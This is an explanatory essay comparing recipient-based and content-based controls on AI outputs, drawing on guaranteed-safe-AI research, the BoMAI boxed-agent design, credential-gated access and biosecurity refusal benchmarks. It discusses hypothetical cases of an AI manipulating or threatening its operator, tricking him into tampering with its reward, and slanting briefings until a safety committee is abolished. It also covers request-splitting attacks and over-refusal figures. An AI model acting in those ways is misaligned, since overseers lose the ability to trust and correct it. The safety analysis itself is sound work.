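# Controlling who receives AI outputs as an alternative to controlling their content

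## How a contained AI can cause harm through the people who read its output

Recipient control permits or blocks an AI system's output according to who would receive it, as when a hospital lets only its pharmacists query a dosing program. The more familiar alternative, content control, permits or blocks an output according to what it says or what form it takes. For example, a chatbot provider might block every answer about nerve agents.

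Both kinds of rule address a problem that physical containment does not solve. Engineers can cut a computer off from the internet, seal its room and disconnect every motor it might operate, but people will still read its output. Human-carried harm is harm that an AI's output causes because a person reads it and then acts on it or passes it on. The problem is clearest in research that tries to prove an AI system safe, because a proof has to state which effects it covers.

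### Guaranteed safe AI and its three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. They consider testing alone too weak for this because testers can miss a serious fault. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

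For example, a program might set the heater in a greenhouse once a minute. The world model consists of equations for how the heater, the sun and the outside air change the temperature, with a stated range for the weather. The specification requires that the air stay below 40 °C for the next 24 hours. The verifier must prove that the program keeps to this limit in all weather within the range. The proof is only as reliable as the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a million and the 1,440 minutes of a day, that bound is about 99.86%.

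The specification in this example concerns the temperature of the air, not the number that the program sends to the heater. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple (2024) argues that rules relating a system's inputs to its outputs can define some useful properties, but no physical kind of safety. For that, the specification must describe events in the environment. The heater program's output leads to such events through well-understood physics, while a page of advice leads to them through whoever reads it.

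### A coarse physical specification and what it misses

Critics of the approach focus on world models, which are hard to build. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also lack accurate data about initial conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compares modelling biological effects in detail to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

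A coarse physical specification avoids most of this work. Engineers draw a boundary around the machine and limit the matter, energy and signals that may cross it. They might allow no solids, liquids or gases to leave, no more than two kilowatts of heat, and no signal except the light of one screen. If so little crosses the boundary, nothing outside will burn, corrode or fall ill from it directly, and the verifier can check this by examining walls, vents and wiring, without having to model cells or molecules. Dalrymple and colleagues call specifications "conservative" when they aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary, and a coarse physical limit is an attempt at one. It would rule out many harmless things, but engineers can measure whether it is met.

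Containing an AI is not enough to prevent harm if a person reads its output. For example, a faulty system could write "50 mg" instead of "5 mg" in a 3,000-character treatment plan, and anyone who followed the plan would give the patient ten times the right dose.

1. The page appears on the screen. Light, heat and signal stay within the limits, as they would for the correct page. The two versions differ by one character.
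2. A nurse reads the page. No further matter or energy leaves the machine.
3. The nurse prepares the injection. The drug, the syringe and the strength of the nurse's hand all come from outside the boundary, so the specification does not count them as effects of the machine.
4. The patient receives ten times the intended dose.

A contained AI can comply with a specification that limits its physical effect at the boundary, and a proof of its compliance can be correct, while its output still leads to large effects outside. A small physical effect at the boundary does imply a small effect beyond it when the light from the output reaches only things like air and concrete, which respond weakly to weak light. But a person who reads the output responds to its meaning, and can act on it with energy and equipment that were already outside.

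Tighter limits on how much a contained AI can output do not solve this problem, because they restrict the number of different messages it could send but not the harm that any one message might lead to. With a cap of one bit, the AI can still answer yes or no, and a wrong yes to "is it safe to restart the pump?" can kill someone. A cap of zero bits makes the AI useless.

None of this refutes guaranteed safe AI, since the framework also allows specifications that are not physical. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the direct alternative, a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and explain why it is hard to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. One could instead require that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to extract beliefs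 from a neural network. The word "harm" also has disputed edge cases, and measurable stand-ins for it tend to stop tracking harm once a system optimises for them. Engineers can therefore check a physical specification that misses the harm text can do to its readers, but they do not know how to write a robust specification that covers it.

### Misuse, mistake and influence

Human-carried harm can come about by three routes, which differ in what the reader is trying to do.

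In misuse, the reader intends the harm. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) discusses a hypothetical case from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group asks an AI to design a lethal virus and the steps to manufacture it, hires a chemistry laboratory to make the DNA and assemble the virus, and spreads it with drones. The design is only information, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They would place checks on the actions as well as on the design, so that DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. These checks would help only where the harm requires a machine that has them. A group could avoid them by using an old synthesiser or a plan that needs no special equipment.

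In cases of mistake, an honest reader unknowingly carries out a harmful output. The nurse with the wrong dose, for example, wants the patient to recover and would stop at once on learning of the error. Misuse and mistake can occur in the same chain of events. If the staff of the hired laboratory take the terrorists' order for ordinary research, they are honest readers carrying out a harmful design.

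Influence occurs when the output changes what the reader believes or wants. For example, a laboratory director might read weekly AI briefings that report every delay the safety committee causes but omit the accidents it prevents. After some months, she comes to see the committee as an obstacle and abolishes it. Every sentence she read may have been true, leaving a fact-checker nothing to correct. Influence and mistake overlap somewhat, since the nurse also acquired a false belief. But a single correction would have fixed the nurse's belief, whereas the director's changed convictions now affect how she judges new information, including corrections.

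None of the routes requires an AI with aims of its own. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss language models that only predict text. Such a model has no plans for its readers, but it may predict what a malign AI would write, and people would then read that text. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, who probably should not be trusted either.

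### The boxed agent

A designer might try to avoid the problem by building an AI that has nothing to gain from affecting the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design of this kind, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It learns by reinforcement, choosing actions to obtain a numerical reward. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints a short text to a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1.

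The agent works in episodes of m steps. In episode i, it maximises the expected value of r(i,0) + r(i,1) + … + r(i,m−1), where r(i,j) is the reward at step j. It gives no weight to rewards from later episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

A capable reward-maximising system could get the most reward by gaining power in the world and taking over the supply of its own reward. BoMAI is designed to address this known danger. It cannot gain from such a plan because its text can affect the outside world only after the operator has left the room, when all the episode's rewards are already fixed.

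That argument assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly, which it has to learn to do. It might settle on a model in which its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds. It could then gain reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later tampers with the cell. Cohen and colleagues counter this by penalizing memory use. The agent gives each candidate model an initial weight proportional to βˡ, where β lies between 0 and 1 and l is the memory that the model uses during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut should need extra memory, so a small β greatly reduces its initial weight. Assuming that such models do need more memory, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The theorem concerns the long run, and they offer only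 informal arguments for the early episodes. They also describe the algorithm as "wildly intractable".

In an appendix to the paper, Cohen and colleagues list the ways information can cross space (matter waves, packets of matter, light and gravitational waves) and sketch a box to block them. The operator sits in a glass chamber inside a near-vacuum, surrounded by a concrete shell, a second vacuum and a second concrete shell with a cage to block electromagnetic radiation. They even consider whether someone outside could locate the operator by the neutrinos his body blocks, but dismiss the idea because a person blocks only about one every few years. The box should keep the operator from sending out more than a chosen number of bits during an episode. Then he interrupts a laser beam, air fills the vacuum layers, the doors unlock, and he walks out remembering what he has read.

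The limit on bits has to end at that point, or the machine would be useless. Cohen and colleagues hope that BoMAI could propose groundbreaking cancer research, for instance, and somebody has to take the proposals to a laboratory. The design removes an incentive for the agent to use the operator as a means, but the operator remains a channel to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can affect that world only by getting the operator to be "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same arrangement, in which the operator can leave the room and come back between episodes.

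The agent's lack of incentive to steer events outside the room protects against some routes to harm more than others, and it helps most against influence. But the agent still has reason to influence the operator inside the room, because he hands out its rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might blackmail him by threatening damage outside, and answer that he could defeat any threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This is a good defence against threats the operator recognises, but it protects him less if his opinions have shifted without his noticing.

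The design offers little protection against wrong answers. The agent has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and Cohen and colleagues note that correctness affects its reward only as far as the operator can recognise it. They do not regard this as a dangerous failure, since people can discover the fault, learn from it and question the agent again, for example by asking for the best argument that its next proposal will fail. That seems right for a research plan that merely produces no results, but a convincing, incorrect drug protocol could injure patients before anyone discovers the fault.

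BoMAI does not prevent its operator from misusing it. The proofs hold regardless of the operator's character. BoMAI learns to earn reward at whatever task the operator sets, so an operator who rewards good pathogen designs will, in the long run, get them.

### Ways to close the gap

One way to close the gap is to include the readers in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and suggest a cruder method. The model defines a set of things that each person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes everything a determined and skilled reader could do with a text, almost no informative text will pass, but if it leaves out the worst behaviour, the guarantee rests on an assumption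 about people that the verifier has not checked. A critic quoted in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asked how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", that is, a set certain to contain every way in which real people might react.

Content control reduces this risk by restricting what the AI can output. A provider can restrict the form, as in a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI that interacts only with a theorem-proving program and may only add to a library of formal facts. It can also judge the substance, as in their example of a system that screens genetic sequences and rejects those that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic substances. Content control works best where the permitted outputs are narrow and a machine can check them. It is harder to apply to open-ended advice,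 because the provider again faces the full problem of defining "harmful".

Recipient control restricts who receives an AI's output and leaves the content unchanged. A recipient is the person or organisation to whom the provider delivers the output. A colleague who is forwarded a copy is a reader but not a recipient. For BoMAI, recipient control would be a rule about who may enter the room as operator. It is clearly relevant to misuse, and less obviously to mistake and influence, which can affect readers of good character. It also requires a different kind of evidence, because a verifier may be able to prove facts about delivery even when it can prove nothing about what a reader will do afterwards.

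Under a pure content control, the decision to release an output depends only on the output, so it is the same whether the text would go to a virologist or a terrorist. A pure recipient control considers only the intended recipient, so an approved virologist can get a protocol for growing a dangerous virus on the same terms as a soup recipe. A rule such as "protocols for dangerous viruses go only to approved virologists" depends on both, so the provider has to classify the text and identify the person.

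## The argument for judging the recipient instead of the content

Let o be an output and u the user who would receive it. Each rule returns 1 if the provider should deliver the output and 0 if the provider should block it.

- A content rule is a function C(o). Its value is the same for every user.
- A recipient rule is a function R(u). Its value is the same for every output.
- A joint rule is a function J(o, u). Its value can differ from one pair to the next.

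If an approved virologist and a stranger both ask for the soup recipe and the virus protocol, most people would want both users to get the recipe and only the virologist to get the protocol. No content rule can produce this result, because C(protocol) is a single number, so either both users get the protocol or neither does. No recipient rule can produce it either, because keeping the protocol from the stranger requires setting R(stranger) to 0, which also denies him the recipe. A joint rule can treat all four pairs of output and user correctly. For m outputs and n users there are 2ᵐ content rules, 2ⁿ recipient rules and 2ᵐⁿ joint rules, or 4, 4 and 16 in this example.

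A joint rule is fairly easy to apply in a database. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tests language models that turn a user's question into a database query. A policy lists the tables and columns that each role may read, and the system should run a query only if the user may read everything it uses. In one set-up, one model writes the query and another checks it against the user's permissions. Because columns have names, even an ordinary program could do this check exactly. Free text has no such labels, so somebody has to decide what it is about.

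### Why a list is easier to verify than a meaning

Recipient control appeals to people who want proofs because membership of a list is a precise property. The requirement is that every output goes to a user on the approved list. An engineer can prove that a program meets it, since the program only compares an account identifier with a finite list. The matching requirement for content is that no output belongs to the set of harmful outputs, and nobody knows how to specify that set. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue on theoretical grounds that no filter can reliably separate permissible from impermissible text by its meaning. They recommend that providers treat the matter as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

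Errors also spread differently when a provider judges recipients instead of content. Anyone who learns of a gap in a content filter can exploit it, while a wrongly approved user gains access for himself and the people he shares it with, and the provider can close his account.

The proof about the list shows only that each output went to an account in A. It does not show whether the person at the keyboard owns the account, whether the owner belonged on the list, or what the reader did with the output. If a hospital limits its dosing program to pharmacists, a verifier can confirm that only accounts marked "pharmacist" receive answers, but would need the hospital's staff records to check that the right accounts were marked.

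### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the idea of using procedures to control how people use an AI system. At the time, developers who worried about misuse were mostly debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane proposed that they keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely. He compared this to a keycard, which lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

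Shevlane divides controls on use into two groups. Developers build software-level controls into the AI system itself and procedural controls into the process for getting access to it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software-level control. It could instead vet its users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients, which is a procedural control and also a form of recipient control. His early example of the approach is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through its servers. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and decided the rest case by case.

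Shevlane's reasons for keeping a model on a server raise a difficulty for controlling who receives its outputs. He points out that a developer cannot take back information it has shared, and that people easily pass information on. He adds that practical knowledge has no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the beneficial uses but too little for the harmful ones. All of this is also true of outputs. A provider can close an account, but it cannot retrieve a protocol it has already sent to that account. Structured access therefore gives a developer firm control over the model but much weaker control over outputs the model has already produced.

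### The four premises

One could go further than Shevlane and claim that recipient control is enough on its own. The argument would have four premises:

1. Whether an output does harm depends, for many outputs, on who reads it.
2. Facts about readers are easier to check than the harmfulness of text.
3. Harm comes only from readers who intend it.
4. What an approved reader learns stays with that reader.

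The conclusion is that a provider can prevent human-carried harm by checking its readers, and does not have to judge its outputs.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to prefer checking readers to checking text, and premises 3 and 4 are meant to show that nothing else is needed. If harm comes only from readers who intend it, and outputs never travel beyond approved readers, then a provider that approves only well-meaning people has removed every source of harm. But the argument works only if each premise is true in a strong sense. Premise 1 covers only "many outputs", so others could still be dangerous whoever reads them.

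### When the danger depends on the reader

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a "grey zone" of requests whose harmfulness depends on who makes them and why. One example is the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs the answer to choose a target, but it could also interest someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The answer is the same text in both cases, as premise 1 claims.

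If 1,000 people ask the same question and two of them mean harm, a content rule must either refuse everyone, including the 998 honest users, or help the two who are dangerous. Wybitul calls these errors over-refusal and under-refusal. He considers under-refusal serious because an attacker can split a request the system would refuse into several ordinary-looking questions it would answer.

The wording of a request reveals little about the person who wrote it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) varies the intent that a prompt suggests while keeping the task fixed. It reports that models that look safe on average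 can still behave inconsistently across matched prompts, sometimes after only a minor paraphrase. A biosafety certificate is harder to fake than the wording of a request, which anyone can change.

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from their example. They stopped training the model to guess the user's intent and trained it to judge its own output. Each response receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. An unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is, so the model learns to give as much help as the safety policy allows. They compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest.

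This result weakens the case for recipient control somewhat, because a content rule can allow responses other than a full answer or a refusal. But an expert who needs the details still does not get them. GPT-5, trained in the new way, answered the firework question by withholding the figures and suggesting that a professional consult the safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets. A licensed pyrotechnician and an arsonist who typed the same words would get the same reply.

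### When the output is dangerous in anyone's hands

Premise 1 does not hold for every output. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 questions to test when language models refuse to discuss biology. The questions fall into three sets, each with its own recommended rule.

| Set | Questions | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow topics with the highest risk, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who test whether the safeguards work |
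| Biomedical dual-use research of concern: for example, general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology: harmless topics, including some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

The right decision depends on the reader only for the middle set. The sizes of the sets reflect the design of the test, and Marshall and colleagues consider the catastrophic material a tiny fraction of biology. But that material still undermines the claim that controlling recipients is enough, because it could do the most damage.

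Some outputs may need to be withheld even from verified scientists, who are nearly all trustworthy, because small risks add up across readers. If each of n readers has an independent probability p of misusing, losing or leaking an output, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 readers and a p of 0.1%, this is about 63%. A provider could accept that for an output that might cause a burglary, but not for one that might cause a pandemic. Cutting the list to ten readers lowers the probability to about 1%, which is still high for an output that might cause a pandemic.

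*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole systems. It would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need and organisational responsibility, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. But it sets a "Capability Boundary", above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however access is controlled.

### Readers who intend no harm

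Premise 3, that harm comes only from readers who intend it, is false. Any sensible vetting process would approve the nurse who follows the treatment plan with the tenfold overdose. The error is in the text, so it would injure the patient whichever approved nurse read it.

Some outputs are correct but still harm a reader who means well. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. For example, most people who ask how long a person can go without food are just curious, but the answer could worsen the condition of someone with anorexia. The paper's dataset contains 1,507 instructions of this kind, each paired with a medical condition or a criminal record. The 18 models tested, all now outdated, refused an average of 18.6% of them even when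 told about the user. The medical cases support premise 1, since the harm depends on the reader, and contradict premise 3, since the reader intends none. Vetting also handles these cases poorly, because the provider would have to keep a few vulnerable people from seeing text that is safe for almost everyone, and a professional credential would not identify them, since even a doctor can have an eating disorder.

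A defender of recipient control could reply that providers should vet for competence as well as intent. Shevlane's version already allows for this, since he wants to prevent harmful use "whether the harm is intended by the user or not", and the people his developer refuses access for medical diagnosis need not be malicious. Vetting for competence would sometimes help, since an experienced pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose of a common drug. It would help less with a new drug or an unfamiliar method, where even an expert consults the AI because she does not know the answer.

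Competence is an even less certain protection against influence. The best evidence on how strongly AI can influence readers is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, first released in June 2026. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

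The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the proposals, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

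The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even among participants who knew more about an issue. Its lead was 5.4 points in that group and 7.0 points among the less informed. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

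When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. The study still shows that text can change the views and actions of people who had no harmful purpose for vetting to detect. But the participants were paid volunteers, the AI had instructions to persuade them, and giving to charity is not a harm, so the study does not establish that ordinary AI advice corrupts its readers. A laboratory director who reads AI briefings every week would have far more exposure than a participant who had one conversation, though nobody has measured whether repeated exposure makes the effect last.

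The intervention that reduced the AI's advantage limited its outputs, partly through a cap on length, which is a content control. Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI write messages about as long as the debaters', some 50 words instead of almost 300, and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

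Deliberate harm does come from readers who intend it, but this weaker version of premise 3 supports only the conclusion that recipient control can prevent misuse.

Even for misuse, premises 2 and 3 have to be about the same facts. Facts such as a reader's name, employer or licence are easy to check, but premise 3 depends on the reader's intention. Marshall and colleagues list the difficulty of verifying "intent, not just identity" among the obstacles to giving scientists special access. A licence is evidence of good intentions, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often vetting approves the wrong people. Premise 4 likewise depends on how often approved readers share what they learn. Both are empirical questions, and the evidence on them comes later.

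### Wybitul's access controls

Wybitul's proposal is more modest than the four-premise argument, despite the title of his paper. Under his four-part framework, the provider would refuse grey-zone requests by default and let users unlock particular kinds of knowledge by proving facts about themselves.

The provider and experts in each field sort sensitive topics into categories by subject and risk. They could start from existing schemes, such as laboratory biosafety levels. Since those schemes mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, the experts would have to break the entries down into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul finds some encouragement in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. He concedes that some harmful knowledge may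 consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs.

**Credentials.** Each category has its own verification requirement. Wybitul gives an example for the biology of pathogens:

| Risk | Example of content | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a method of gene editing | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

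For moderate risks, the provider could use a commercial identity service or ORCID, a register of researchers, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. This check mainly creates a record for investigators and deters people who do not want their names in it. For high risks, the provider would rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

The system checks whether each model output belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials.

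If the user lacks the credential and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model write its response but keep more detailed logs and review the text before the user sees it. The system can also answer with a modified version of the model or tighten restrictions on users who repeatedly break the rules.

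The case for this framework is strongest where providers already refuse. If a provider asks for credentials only when it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing and some gain an answer. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety, as long as the requirements are strict enough to stop nearly all attackers. Marshall and colleagues' results suggest that many users could benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, the highest rate among the 52 models they tested, but it also refused almost a quarter of the questions that everyone should be able to ask. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between the two, where a credential would be most informative. Over-refusal is not inevitable, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the restricted questions to 73.5% between May and July 2026, with almost no change in how it treated the harmless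 ones.

Reducing under-refusal burdens users, who must now pass verification to get answers that previously required none. Wybitul estimates this burden for a deliberately crude system that demands verification for every query about pathogens. He searched the topic labels of a million anonymised conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words related to the field and found matches in 0.85% of them. For comparison, he notes that an existing content filter wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

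The 0.85% figure probably overestimates the share of pathogen queries, since his search terms included fragments as broad as "cell" and "neuro". It is also an average over all users of the free and Pro versions of Claude, and the burden would be very uneven, since a microbiology student might face the check every day and a novelist might never face it. Students learn about viral surface proteins from ordinary textbooks, so requiring biosafety certification could inconvenience them more than it hinders an attacker who owns the same books.

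An attacker could also go to another provider. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 questions that Marshall and colleagues wanted models to withhold from general users. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful. A credential check or a refusal keeps an answer from an attacker only if he cannot get an equally good one elsewhere.

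Wybitul did not test the framework. He calls it a high-level proposal and says that nobody had validated any of the methods he suggests for classifying outputs by risk. Companies have since begun to verify some users. For instance, *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to advanced AI, lists Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Still, Marshall and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had systematically deployed verification by institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity.

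### Gating a category and gating a whole model

Wybitul's framework depends on both the output and the user. A classifier assigns each output to a category, and the system releases it only to users who hold the credential for that category. The system therefore has to classify the text before it knows whether to ask for a credential, but recipient control was supposed to avoid having to judge content.

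The classifier's errors therefore limit what credentials can achieve. Suppose the classifier misses a restricted output with probability q, and an attacker who applies for the credential gets it with probability v. On a single attempt, he obtains the output with probability q + (1 − q)v. If q is 5% and v is 1%, that probability is 5.95%. Perfect vetting would reduce it only to 5%, because an output the classifier misses goes to anyone who asks.

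But the classifier in a joint rule has a simpler task than a filter that has to decide alone, because it can detect whether a text is about virology without determining whether it is harmful. Its false alarms also do less harm. A filter that wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question denies her the answer, while Wybitul's system only checks a credential that she may already have. The provider can therefore set the classifier to flag more text, so that it misses less of the text it should catch.

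Wybitul considers three ways to build the classifier:

- A separate program can examine the text as the model writes it. Providers already do this, but the program is often less capable than the model so that it can keep up, and attackers can exploit the difference.
- The developer can concentrate restricted knowledge in special modules inside the model. When a virology question activates the virology module, an outside mechanism notices and checks the user's authorisation. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge stored in it. This method is entirely theoretical.
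- The developer can train separate models with different knowledge and send each user to the one that matches his authorisation.

The last option amounts to gating a whole model. The provider checks the user once, before granting access, and does not have to classify anything afterwards. The rule for each model is R(u), and the term q drops out of the attacker's chances. Wybitul considers this option very robust, since a model cannot reveal knowledge it does not contain. He also considers it impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of versions. That objection is weaker for a provider worried about only one or two fields.

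Gating is much cruder if the provider has only one model. Wybitul estimates that more than 99% of conversations have nothing to do with pathogens, and all of those users would also have to pass the check. If the provider keeps a second model for the public, the developer must decide what that model should not know. This is still a judgement about content, but the developer makes it once for each model, with time to consult experts and run tests, rather than for every output. The judgement can be hard to enforce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI models, warns that people can partly restore filtered-out capabilities by training a model further, and concludes that no single layer of protection is sufficient. Further training is mainly a danger when users can download the model, rather than only use it on the provider's servers.

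Whole-model gating is the purest form of recipient control and the easiest to verify, because it only requires proof that unapproved accounts cannot reach the model. It also gives approved users everything the model can produce, including the wrong dose, the slanted briefing and, unless the developer has removed it, the material that Marshall and colleagues would withhold from almost everyone.

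## What vetting can and cannot establish about a recipient

With whole-model gating, safety depends almost entirely on whom the provider approves. Before granting access, the provider can check an applicant's identity, affiliation, credentials, stated purpose and past conduct. These checks are useful, but none of them directly reveals what the applicant intends to do with the outputs, which is the most important fact for preventing misuse.

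### What a provider can check

An identity check, such as comparing a passport with a live photograph, is evidence that a real, named person opened the account. It also leaves a record for investigators and helps the provider recognise someone it has already banned. But someone else may be using the account within minutes of the check if the owner lends, sells or loses control of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had recently disrupted, describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Even a perfect identity check on the account's owner would have provided no information about that customer.

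Affiliation is evidence that an organisation knows the applicant and could discipline him if he misbehaved. The affiliation ends when he leaves, but the provider finds out only if somebody reports his departure. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, deals with this by having each laboratory add and remove its own staff in a national database. The strength of the evidence also depends on the organisation, since a company whose only employee is the applicant can vouch for him as easily as a university can.

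A credential, such as a pharmacist's licence or a biosafety certificate, is evidence of training. It also shows that the issuing authority found nothing to disqualify the holder when it last checked. Skills can fade after that, and the authority can withdraw the licence. A withdrawn licence looks the same on paper as a valid one, so a provider learns more by asking the authority than by reading the document.

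The stated purpose is the only item on the list that concerns the applicant's plans, and it is the easiest to falsify because the applicant writes it. It still has some value because the provider can compare it with what the user later does and close the account if the two don't match. Even an honest statement tends to go out of date quickly. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 126 new work objectives for its 230 registered organisations, along with 551 changes to existing objectives or their attached documents.

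Vetting can check past conduct through criminal records and the applicant's history with the provider. A record of misuse is a good reason to refuse someone, but a clean record is weaker evidence, because misuse may have gone undetected and every first-time offender had a clean record before the offence. Any record also becomes out of date when the person does something new.

These checks do not observe intent. Two virologists in the same laboratory, u₁ and u₂, could give their true names, hold the same certificate, have clean records and propose the same vaccine project, while one of them plans to release a virus. A recipient rule, written earlier as R(u), is supposed to depend on the user u, but the provider can base its decision only on the facts it sees about the user, f(u). If f(u₁) = f(u₂), it must approve both virologists or refuse both. Another check helps only if it finds a fact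 on which they differ.

Vetting can still reduce misuse because some of these facts correlate with intent. Someone planning an attack, for example, may be less willing to give a real name. But the correlation can be weak, and people who know which facts the provider checks can try to weaken it further.

Watching someone work reveals more than an application form does, but it can still leave their intent unclear. One user in Anthropic's report, who worked in what the company considered a credible institutional context, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Another user built an atlas of animal venoms with the stated aim of finding painkillers, though the same tools could have produced harmful compounds. Anthropic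 concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. It could establish that the venom researcher had evaded its regional restrictions, and it banned the account for that reason.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and both it and OpenAI have begun to run them. These positions are compatible if the programmes test for legitimacy instead of intent. The programmes then depend on legitimate researchers very rarely meaning harm, and on other safeguards against approved users who later decide to cause it.

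### Why the number of attackers who pass matters

In a hypothetical case, a provider receives 1,000,000 applications, 100 of them from people who mean harm. Vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 949,905 | 49,995 | 999,900 |
| Total | 949,910 | 50,090 | 1,000,000 |

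The provider refuses about 526 legitimate people for every malicious one it stops, but the share of malicious people falls from 1 in 10,000 among applicants to about 1 in 190,000 among approved users. This trade-off might be worthwhile for ordinary crime. If each malicious user would steal £1,000, vetting reduces the total loss from £100,000 to £5,000.

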